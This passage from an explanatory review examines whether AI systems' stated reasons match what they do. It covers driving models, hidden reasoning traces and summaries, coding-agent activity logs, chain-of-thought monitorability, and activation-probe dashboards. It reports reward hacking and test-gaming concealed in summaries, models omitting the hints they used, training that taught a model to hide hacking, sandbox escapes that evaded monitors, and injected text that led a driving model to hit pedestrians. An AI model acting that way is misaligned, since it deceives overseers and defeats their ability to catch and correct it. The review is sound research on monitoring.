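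Even for this model, the effect is small in absolute terms. Negating the reason moved the end of the path about 2 metres more than paraphrasing it did. A car that continues at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, while one that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops after 25 metres. If the stated reason decided whether the car stopped, negating it should move the endpoint by tens of metres. Many of the edited decisions were milder than a full stop, which lowers the average, but probably not to 2 metres.

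Nobody would expect one sentence to matter as much as every camera, so camera blanking is a harsh standard of comparison. But it is lenient for speed, because Cercola and colleagues found that this model's speed depends far more on its motion history than on its cameras.

Reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between reason and path, but comparing the two Alpamayo models cannot isolate its effect. Manalu and colleagues say the models differ only in their later training, in which Alpamayo-1.5 also received reinforcement learning. However, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *VLADriveBench* that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger vision-language network and more training data.

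### Whether the reasoning is a by-product

A year earlier, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that the reasoning in such models is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. They trained several versions of one vision-language model on about 50,000 driving examples, leaving out different information each time. In simulated driving, the version that wrote its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100, the version without reasoning 92.6, and a version with neither reasoning nor images 92.5. A version that had images and wrote its reasoning, but received no information about the car's motion or route, scored only 79.2.

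These results show that a model can reach the same score without reasoning, but not whether the version trained with reasoning uses it. Each version is a separate model and may have learned its own way to plan. To test whether the version trained with reasoning depends on it, someone would have to give that model faulty reasoning and check whether its driving changes.

Manalu and colleagues make this objection, but they don't mention that Song and colleagues also ran a faulty-thermometer experiment. Song and colleagues took the model trained with reasoning, replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and then let it plan. Its simulated driving score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. This is better evidence for the by-product hypothesis than the training comparison is, though moderate changes in the path may not show up in an average score, and the test had no paraphrase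 control.

The researchers also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right. The model reversed its planned manoeuvre, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction, which matched the unchanged images. For these models, the motion history influenced the direction more than the written reason did.

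### False reasons in a moving car

A small shift in one plan could still matter if the car replans many times a second and the same false reason affects every plan. Nguyen and colleagues, who work at Uber, tested this with Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, a false reason about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Each change was in the direction the words implied. The earlier experiment could not show this because it measured distances without a sign. When the researchers kept inserting the reason about a car as the model drove, after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than in the matched run.

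The researchers then placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text telling the model that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model always stopped when it generated its own reasons. When given the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The researchers conclude that the reason has more influence when the obstacle is less visually prominent, though four runs per condition are too few to show how prominent an obstacle must be for the model to stop despite the text.

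These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real recordings, so it may interpret simulated images less well and rely more on the text. Manalu and colleagues used recordings in the model's own format, so their figures are a better guide to ordinary driving.

When a model's written reasons influence its driving, mistakes in those reasons can be dangerous. On one suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and it failed to finish all four times it tried. When the researchers replaced its reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

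ORION's plans also changed when the researchers replaced its text, but the text's meaning didn't matter. Inserting a reason that had accompanied braking throughout a run shortened the planned distance at 81.9 percent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it at 81.4 percent of steps, by an average of 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION was trained on images from CARLA, so unfamiliar images can't explain this result. If the researchers had replaced the text once and checked only whether the path moved, they would have wrongly concluded that the meaning of the reason changed the plan.

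### Comparing the reason with the path

Passengers and safety auditors can't edit a model's reasons as it drives, so they can only compare those reasons with what the car does, which can mislead them. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving over 74 to 100 percent of the distance, depending on the scene. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell to 13 percent as it approached a stopped car, because it kept writing that it should slow down after it had slowed to a crawl. Anyone judging by agreement would have trusted ORION more, although the meaning of its reasons had no detectable influence on its path.

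Manalu and colleagues found the same reversal for steering. When AutoVLA's stated direction was left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, even though changing the meaning of the stated reason moved Alpamayo-1.5's path more than AutoVLA's.

They also erased the object a model had named, along with its shadow and reflections, from the camera images and ran the model again. The new text never treated the missing object as present, so the text does reflect what is in view. But the planned path did not always match the new text. In one case, erasing an object changed Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the planned path stayed almost the same.

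The count of 71 in 155 may make Alpamayo-1.5 look worse than it is, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how a bend in the road can distort such a comparison. In its example, the model plans to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the road curves right, so the path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moves from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the stated reason.

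Yu and colleagues wanted to use this comparison to raise an alarm while the car is driving. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 and first checked the reasons by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

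The best monitor gave a language model the reason, the path and the car's position relative to its lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. It was less precise at detecting danger, catching seven of nine unsafe paths but also flagging 18 of 91 safe ones. It also depended on people to remove the unreliable reasons first. Still, a monitor like this can be useful even if the reason doesn't cause the path, because disagreement between two outputs of the same model is a sign that something may be wrong.

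Yu and colleagues cite *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) as motivation. These NVIDIA researchers altered the camera images of 1,996 driving scenes with noise, fog or brightness changes, and ran Alpamayo-R1 on the clean and altered versions. The model's paths for the two versions differed by an average of 4.1 metres when its stated reason stayed the same and 21.8 metres when the reason changed.

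This does not show that the changed reason moved the path. Suppose fog hides a lorry and the network loses track of it. The stated reason changes from keeping a distance to continuing along a clear road, and the planned path speeds up. Both changes follow from losing the lorry, and restoring the old reason might not slow the car. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the relationship correlational and suggest that the text and the path may draw on shared representations. The ratio is therefore compatible with the results of editing Alpamayo-R1's reasons, where swapping or negating the decision had only 2 to 3 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras.

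The 21.8 metres combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so it is not the distance between the two cars. Spread evenly, it would come to about 2.7 metres at each point. The link between the stated reason and the path also weakened as the images got worse. With mild noise, paths differed 12.8 times as much when the reason changed as when it stayed the same. With the heaviest noise, they differed only 2.7 times as much, because paths shifted considerably even when the reason stayed the same. An unchanged reason is therefore weaker evidence of an unchanged path when the camera images are poor.

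### Giving stated reasons control over the path

One proposed remedy is to train models on better reasons. Training examples usually pair a path with an explanation that a person or another model wrote afterwards. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, instead took both the path and the explanation from rule-based planners. The planners' code records which limits applied, which manoeuvres it evaluated and why it rejected some of them. The researchers turned each record into text and trained a model to write that text and then the path.

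With three cameras, the average distance between the model's path and the planner's over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasons to 0.26 metres with detailed reasons. The share of paths that missed by more than a set limit fell from 8.3 to 6.4 percent. Shorter reasons gave most of the improvement in distance.

Gao and colleagues argue that this ties the reasoning to the motion by construction. That is true of the planner that produced the training examples, since its recorded steps determined its path. But the trained model is a different system, and it could learn to imitate the text and the path separately. Reasons improved the result this time, but the comparison with a model trained without reasons has the same weakness as the one by Song and colleagues. The main experiments don't test whether editing the reasons changes the path, so it remains unclear whether the model uses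 its reasons. All the tests took place in simulation.

A more direct approach is to reject planned paths that contradict the stated facts. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, left an existing driving planner unchanged and had a separate vision-language model list facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the free distance ahead. The planner proposes 32 paths and ranks them. A fixed rule removes any path that contradicts these facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light, and the car takes the highest-ranked path left. If none is left, it keeps the planner's original choice.

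When the rule changes the path, the system can show exactly which fact caused the change. The fact causes the change whether or not it is true. In the simulator, the relevant fact was confirmed for only 40 percent of the 1,221 changes, so a display of these reasons would often have correctly shown what caused the change while stating something false.

The effect on driving is less certain. On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised a score combining safety, progress and comfort from 41.2 to 43.6. Some of that gain could come from moving the car off the planner's preferred path, so the researchers built a control that changed the path in the same scenes without consulting any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the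 margin over the equivalent control was 3.6 points, and its interval stayed above zero. Accurate facts can evidently help, but the model's own facts may not yet be accurate enough, since it missed about a third of the red lights in real images.

Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to a learned component that re-ranked the paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the difficult scenes. But its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time, and the facts did not improve its score. Unlike the fixed rule, this component left no record of which fact had changed a path.

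The rule explains only why a path was rejected. The original planner still chooses among the remaining paths for reasons that nobody can read, and the rule cannot reject a path because of a hazard that is missing from the fact sheet.

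## Reasoning summaries and activity logs in chatbots and coding agents

Driving models typically write a sentence or two, which researchers can read verbatim. A chatbot or coding agent may write thousands of words before it answers, and most users never see them. The reasoning trace may omit the fact that drove the action, or the trace may include it but the summary or on-screen display may leave it out.

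In a hypothetical example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one test. The agent leaves the bug in place and makes the program return the expected answer for that test's input.

| Stage | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The shortcut wins because it is quick and the test is the only check | |
| Reasoning trace | "The real fault is hard to find. Returning 42 for this input will pass." | That the lack of other checks favoured the shortcut |
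| Reasoning summary | "Examined the failing test and chose a targeted change." | That the program is still broken |
| Screen | "Thought for 14 seconds" | The change itself |

Nothing in the table is false, but a user who sees only the last line has no reason to inspect the code.

### From the computation to the trace

Researchers at Anthropic measured the first of these losses in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

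The researchers asked each question with and without the hint, so a switch in the answer shows the hint's influence independently of the trace. Claude's traces were longer on average when they left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to follow the hints more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of six setups it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

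Planted hints are artificial, but traces can be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, it can't have based both answers on the same knowledge of their lengths, even if each trace looks sensible. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

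Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why models write out their reasoning in a trace, or "chain of thought". The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a word or part of a word. A result computed near the top can reach the lower layers again only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when the task doesn't require it.

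Korbak and colleagues point out that hint experiments don't separate a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. Copying a hinted answer takes very few steps, so these experiments probably measured mostly propensity. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work in which sufficiently difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. It proposes scoring reasoning traces for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Both scores are easy to compute with another language model, but neither tests whether the written steps caused the answer.

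### How much models can now leave out

AI models' ability to reason without writing out their steps improved considerably in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with maths problems that models must solve without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student an estimated six minutes or so. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the estimate was about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

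Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors. OpenAI says it did not intend this (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Ordinary progress in AI may make models harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what appears in its trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

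AISI tested whether models can control what appears in their reasoning by telling them to leave out specified content. Recent models did this more reliably than earlier ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. A developer may also not know that its model has this ability. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before a benchmark of this ability existed, and that the model scores higher on it than any current model.

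### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also unintentionally teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well through a shortcut that the task's designers did not want, like the agent's change in the table above. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng quotes.

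Over the run, hacking-related words in the traces became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

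Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and the number grew in line with the signs of hacking, to 126. The number of hacks it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model still mentioned most of its hacks, but it used far fewer of the words that a monitor might search for. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

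One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### From the trace to the summary

Users of the leading commercial models usually can't read the trace. Anthropic showed raw reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then switched to summaries with Claude 4, using a smaller model to condense long traces. Anthropic now tells developers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought". Developers can choose between a summary and an empty field, which is the default on many models, and they pay the same for either. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide for Claude 4, the limit a developer sets on a model's reasoning applies to the full trace rather than the summary.

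OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes hidden reasoning that helps the model plan, use tools and compare alternatives. Developers cannot see the raw text, but they can request a summary. In the forum post *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a user complains that Google's AI Studio, a tool for developers, replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with a summary. By contrast, a developer in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people can run on their own computers, gives full access to its reasoning text.

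When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave three reasons for withholding the raw traces: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. Competitive advantage matters here because a rival could use raw traces to train its own model. On monitoring, OpenAI argued that a trace is useful only if the company does not train it to follow content rules or please users, and it did not want to show users text without that training. Anthropic has said that showing summaries instead of raw traces prevents misuse.

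Outsiders can seldom check what the summary leaves out, because the companies withhold the trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the two for Claude models and found that the hidden traces were about five times as long as the displayed summaries. In nine of 18 traces from Claude Opus on competition maths problems, the model stated the answer before deriving it. If a summary kept the derivation but did not show that the answer came first, a remembered or guessed answer would look like one the model had worked out.

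Length alone doesn't measure this kind of loss, since a good summary could be a fifth as long and keep everything important. A better test would repeat the hint experiment on both texts. The probability that a user sees a hint that influenced the answer is

P(seen) = P(trace mentions it) × P(summary keeps it) × P(screen shows the summary)

where each later term assumes that the hint survived the step before. If the trace mentions a hint 25 percent of the time, the summary keeps 60 percent of those mentions and the app always shows the summary, the user sees the hint 15 percent of the time. The 60 percent is invented for illustration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have both texts and could measure the real figure for their own models.

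A model uses its reasoning trace as it writes an answer, so the trace can affect the answer. The summary is written for the user and is not part of that process. In multi-turn conversations, developers send Claude's reasoning block back to the model in the same way whether or not it came with a visible summary. Rewording the summary would therefore change the user's beliefs without affecting what the model does next.

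A reasoning summary can be empty even when the model did reason. In spring 2026, a responder in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reproduced a fault in which OpenAI's "concise" setting returned empty summaries on several GPT-5 models, while two other settings still worked.

### What a coding agent shows while it works

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits programs, sometimes for hours without supervision. Its interface usually combines three kinds of display, which relate to the agent's actions in very different ways.

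- **Progress list:** the model writes a list of tasks and ticks them off. A tick records the model's own judgement that a task is finished, and it can be wrong.
- **Thinking indicator:** an animated word or symbol shows that the program is still busy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the word may be a joke such as "finagling", which tells the user nothing about the work.
- **Action log:** the software that carries out the model's requests adds a line for each file it opens or command it runs. The line comes from the same request that causes the action, so it is on the control path.

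The action log is the most trustworthy of the three, but it grows fastest. The Register's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reported that in early 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default view, replacing the names of the files the agent was reading with lines such as "Read 3 files", which users could expand with a keyboard shortcut. Developers objected that they needed the names to check security, audit past sessions and stop a mistaken agent before it wasted money.

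Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News as bcherny. He said early versions could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, while newer ones often ran for minutes, hours or days and produced more output than a terminal could comfortably show. Anthropic's staff had used the condensed view for over a month before its release, and he said most users preferred it. But he admitted that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

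As a remedy, Anthropic changed "verbose mode" to show file paths without the rest of its former output, which moved behind the keyboard shortcut. Many users assumed that verbose mode still produced a large amount of text, and he agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. He also said that Anthropic might hide more as models improved, but that the models were not yet good enough.

"Read 3 files" is a faithful display, because the agent did read three files, but it is inadequate for an operator who wants to know whether they were the right ones. Under Degani and colleagues' principle, whether a display can omit a fact depends on the operator's task. In the discussion with bcherny, a chief technology officer explained that files containing the word "payment" might belong to unrelated parts of a business. He wanted to see the file names in the first three seconds, confirm that the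 agent was looking in the right place, and move on to other work. For someone who only reviews the finished code, the count might be enough.

In May 2026, customers at workshops in London pointed out that the latest versions of Claude Code no longer displayed its running reasoning text, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026). In *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, the user 0o_MrPatrick_o0 reports opening the session logs on his own computer and finding that the "thinking blocks" held an encrypted signature and no text. A user investigating a mistake with such logs could reconstruct the agent's actions but not its stated reasons.

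### Checking an action and checking a reason

Not knowing an agent's reasons matters less if the operator can check its actions directly. If a log shows that an agent edited a configuration file, the operator can compare the file with an earlier version to see whether the edit is there. The operator can also check a model's claim that it ran the tests by looking for the test command in the action log.

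Activity logs record an agent's actions, but there is no such record of its reasons. Suppose an agent explains that it lengthened a time limit because the server was slow. The operator can confirm that the limit changed and that the server was slow, but not that the slowness led to the change. To test that, the operator would have to give the agent the same task with a slow server and with a fast one, running each case several times because agents don't always behave the same way. Few operators will do this for an ordinary edit, so a plausible reason usually goes unchallenged.

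A stated plan is easier to test than a stated reason, because the actions it describes should then appear in the log. One Claude Code user told bcherny that the model often wrote that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, then did not look at them. As long as he could see both the reasoning and the actions, he could interrupt and send the agent back. This check works even if the reasoning is not a true account of the computation, provided the operator can see the plan and enough of the log to notice when the agent departs from it.

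### Why traces remain useful for oversight

A reader can see every action in a log and still not recognise what the agent is trying to do. AISI tested this by letting models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models, the figure was below 15 percent.

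AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The model refused to try to escape in 64 percent of runs and escaped unnoticed in roughly one in six of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but a monitor limited to actions evidently misses a good deal.

Monitors therefore often read the trace as well. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text. According to Korbak and colleagues, models that exploit flaws in their training, manipulate data or obey malicious instructions on a web page often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". One explanation is that developers commonly reward only the final answer during reinforcement learning, which puts less pressure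 on the trace than on the answer to look acceptable.

A reasoning trace that contains a plan to cheat is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate, even if the trace is incomplete. A harmless-looking trace is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have done the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

Reading many traces can reveal a habit that a model only sometimes discloses. If a model mentions a hint in 25 percent of the cases where it uses one, a monitor reading a single trace will probably miss it. Over ten such cases, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent, assuming the omissions are independent. Reading more traces will help far less if the model consistently omits one kind of shortcut, as in most of the setups where Anthropic rewarded models for following hints.

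Korbak and colleagues put more weight on the argument that models need to write out their reasoning for some tasks. They expect many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to another computer, to require long planning and efforts to avoid detection, and a transformer would have to write some of that planning in its trace. They acknowledge that the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions need little planning. AISI's results make these limitations more serious, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written working needs to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks.

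In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of AISI gave his personal view that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehaved, for example by reading their traces. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

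Some of this decline depends on developers' choices. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning could make traces drift from readable English, and that new architectures could let models reason at length without writing it down. They recommend that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's traces, publish the results and consider them before releasing the model. If the measure falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

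They make no recommendation on whether users should see the raw trace. Users who see it could spot and report problems, but a company that publishes its models' reasoning has legal and reputational motives to train that reasoning to look safe. Google's accident shows what such training can do. Showing the names of the files an agent reads carries much less of this risk. If users complain that an agent keeps opening irrelevant files, the company can train it to open fewer of them, which changes what the agent does, not just how it describes its work.

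## Dashboards that read a language model's activations

An operator who cannot see or doesn't trust a chatbot's reasoning may want a display that doesn't depend on the model's own words. Such a display can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard of this kind, called TalkTuner, and let people use it. Two earlier proposals included no tests with users.

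TalkTuner shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social class. These inferences matter because chatbots adapt their answers to the user, and some give worse answers to people who seem less educated. When researchers asked the chatbot for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88 percent of conversations and answered correctly in only 10 percent, while a probe reading its activations was right in 94 percent.

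### How a probe becomes a gauge

The chatbot was Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. At each layer it holds 5,120 numbers for every word or part of a word. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a total of 2 gives 88 percent, and a total of −2 gives 12 percent.

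To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, such as a teenager or someone with a degree. They used four fifths for training and the rest for testing. Training a probe of this kind means choosing the θ that minimises

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖θ‖²

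where y is 1 if the user belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the probe from relying on quirks of the training conversations.

Each group has its own probe, so age alone has four. TalkTuner shows the most probable group for each attribute as a bar with a percentage, or "unknown" at the start of a conversation. The percentage is the probe's confidence, not a measure of how much the attribute affects the answer. A bar could read "female, 90%" even if gender had no effect on the answer.

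Users can also pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100 percent, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. The pin works by adding a vector to the activations:

new x = x + N · v

The vector v points in the direction associated with the chosen group, and N sets the strength of the push. In their tests, Chen and colleagues used N = 8 in ten of the model's layers and repeated the push until the answer was complete.

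### The best reader was not the best control

Chen and colleagues first set v to the probe's own weights, which point in the direction that distinguishes one group from the others. They then trained a second set of probes that worked better.

For the reading probes, the researchers append an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the gender of this user is", and use the activations at its last word. For the control probes, they use the activations at the end of the user's latest message, just before the chatbot answers.

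To test each set, they wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, whose answers might depend on that attribute. They pushed the model towards one group, then towards a contrasting group, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 would be right half the time by guessing.

| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Control probe: accuracy | Reading probe: answers changed as intended | Control probe: answers changed as intended |
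|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

For gender, the reading probe identified the user's gender correctly in about 451 of 480 test conversations, and the control probe did so in about 437. But pushing the model's activations along the reading probe's direction changed the answers as intended for only 24 of 30 questions, compared with 28 for the control probe. That difference is small, but the control probes did better on every attribute, with 117 successes out of 120 in total against 105 for the reading probes, which is unlikely to be chance.

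Under the single label "gender", TalkTuner shows a bar with a number from the reading probe and a pin button that uses the control probe. The two probes use different directions in the model's activations. A designer who chose between them by accuracy alone would display the reading probe, which has the weaker demonstrated effect on the model's answers.

The reading probe may also fail to explain the chatbot's answer, because it relies on an added sentence about the user's gender that is absent when the chatbot writes the answer. That sentence may lead the model to infer something it otherwise would not have, and the bar would then show an inference that played no part in the answer.

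The control probe's value is the better choice for a bar meant to explain the chatbot's answers, but it is less dependable as a description of the user. On comments by 3,044 Reddit users of known gender, the reading probe scored 85 percent and the control probe 70 percent, with men and women weighted equally. A cautious design would calculate both values and warn the user when they disagree.

The table does not establish which information the model normally uses. A plot of the activations for older users suggests that pushing along the reading direction produces values unlike those in ordinary conversations. This, rather than the model ignoring the information, may be why the push worked less well. Both tests also measure whether a strong push can change an answer, not whether the attribute affected the answer the user originally received.

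Still, some effects of the push were serious. When asked how to travel from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on an inference about their social class. This is the strongest argument for such a dashboard, provided that the value it displays is the one that changes the answer.

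### What 19 people noticed

Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly students and researchers, and asked them to plan a trip, a party outfit, and an exercise routine. Each person used an ordinary chat window, then one with the bars, and then one with the bars and pins.

After six messages, the bars for age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Over whole conversations, they were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent). One woman told the chatbot she didn't own any dresses, and the bars changed to show a man with some schooling.

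Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the pins. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his social class to low. Three found that the answers became longer or more detailed when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male, said it made her sad that those settings didn't match her own profile.

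Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Some feared that companies would use the information for advertising. One pointed out that correcting the bar could be unpleasant for someone who had to select "low" for their own social class. But most still wanted the display. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their desire to see the bars in future at 6.1 on average, and their desire to use the pins at 6.0. The sample was small and highly educated, so these ratings are weak evidence of what the general public would want.

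In one case, a man's bar showed "female" while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The bar was wrong about him but consistent with the chatbot's answers, a pattern Chen and colleagues saw several times. Such a bar is more useful for understanding the answers than one that shows the user's gender correctly while the chatbot bases its answers on a different guess. Yet ten participants' trust in the chatbot depended on whether the bars described them correctly, which doesn't test whether the bars explain the answers.

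### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose a user pastes in a letter from her 80-year-old grandfather and asks the chatbot to correct the commas. A probe could detect "older adult" in the activations, because the letter mentions grandchildren and a pension. The chatbot would correct the commas the same way if a teenager had written the letter. The dashboard's bar would therefore show information that the model had represented from the prompt but didn't use for this task.

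Chen and colleagues note that their probes became more accurate in later layers, which suggests that the model builds a representation of the user that goes beyond the raw text. But the model may not use this representation in every answer. In the driving experiments described earlier, a probe detected obstacles almost perfectly while the planned path ran into them.

*Amnesic Probing* tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. The researchers studied the final layer of BERT, a Google language model that predicts words. They trained a probe to detect a grammatical property and removed the directions the probe relied on. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before any removal, it was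 right about 94 percent of the time.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

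The last column is needed because removing anything from a network can harm it. For the first three properties, removing the property did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so BERT was evidently using this information or something closely tied to it. Removing information about where phrases start did no damage, although a probe could find the starts 85 percent of the time. Across the six properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much BERT relied on it.

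The result for phrases applies only to this layer and this task. BERT may already have used the information in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent. A gauge could therefore be informative for one request and irrelevant for the next, even with the same probe and model.

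### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can show only the properties its designers chose in advance. Newer methods train a second language model to describe the activations in words, so that an operator could ask about any property.

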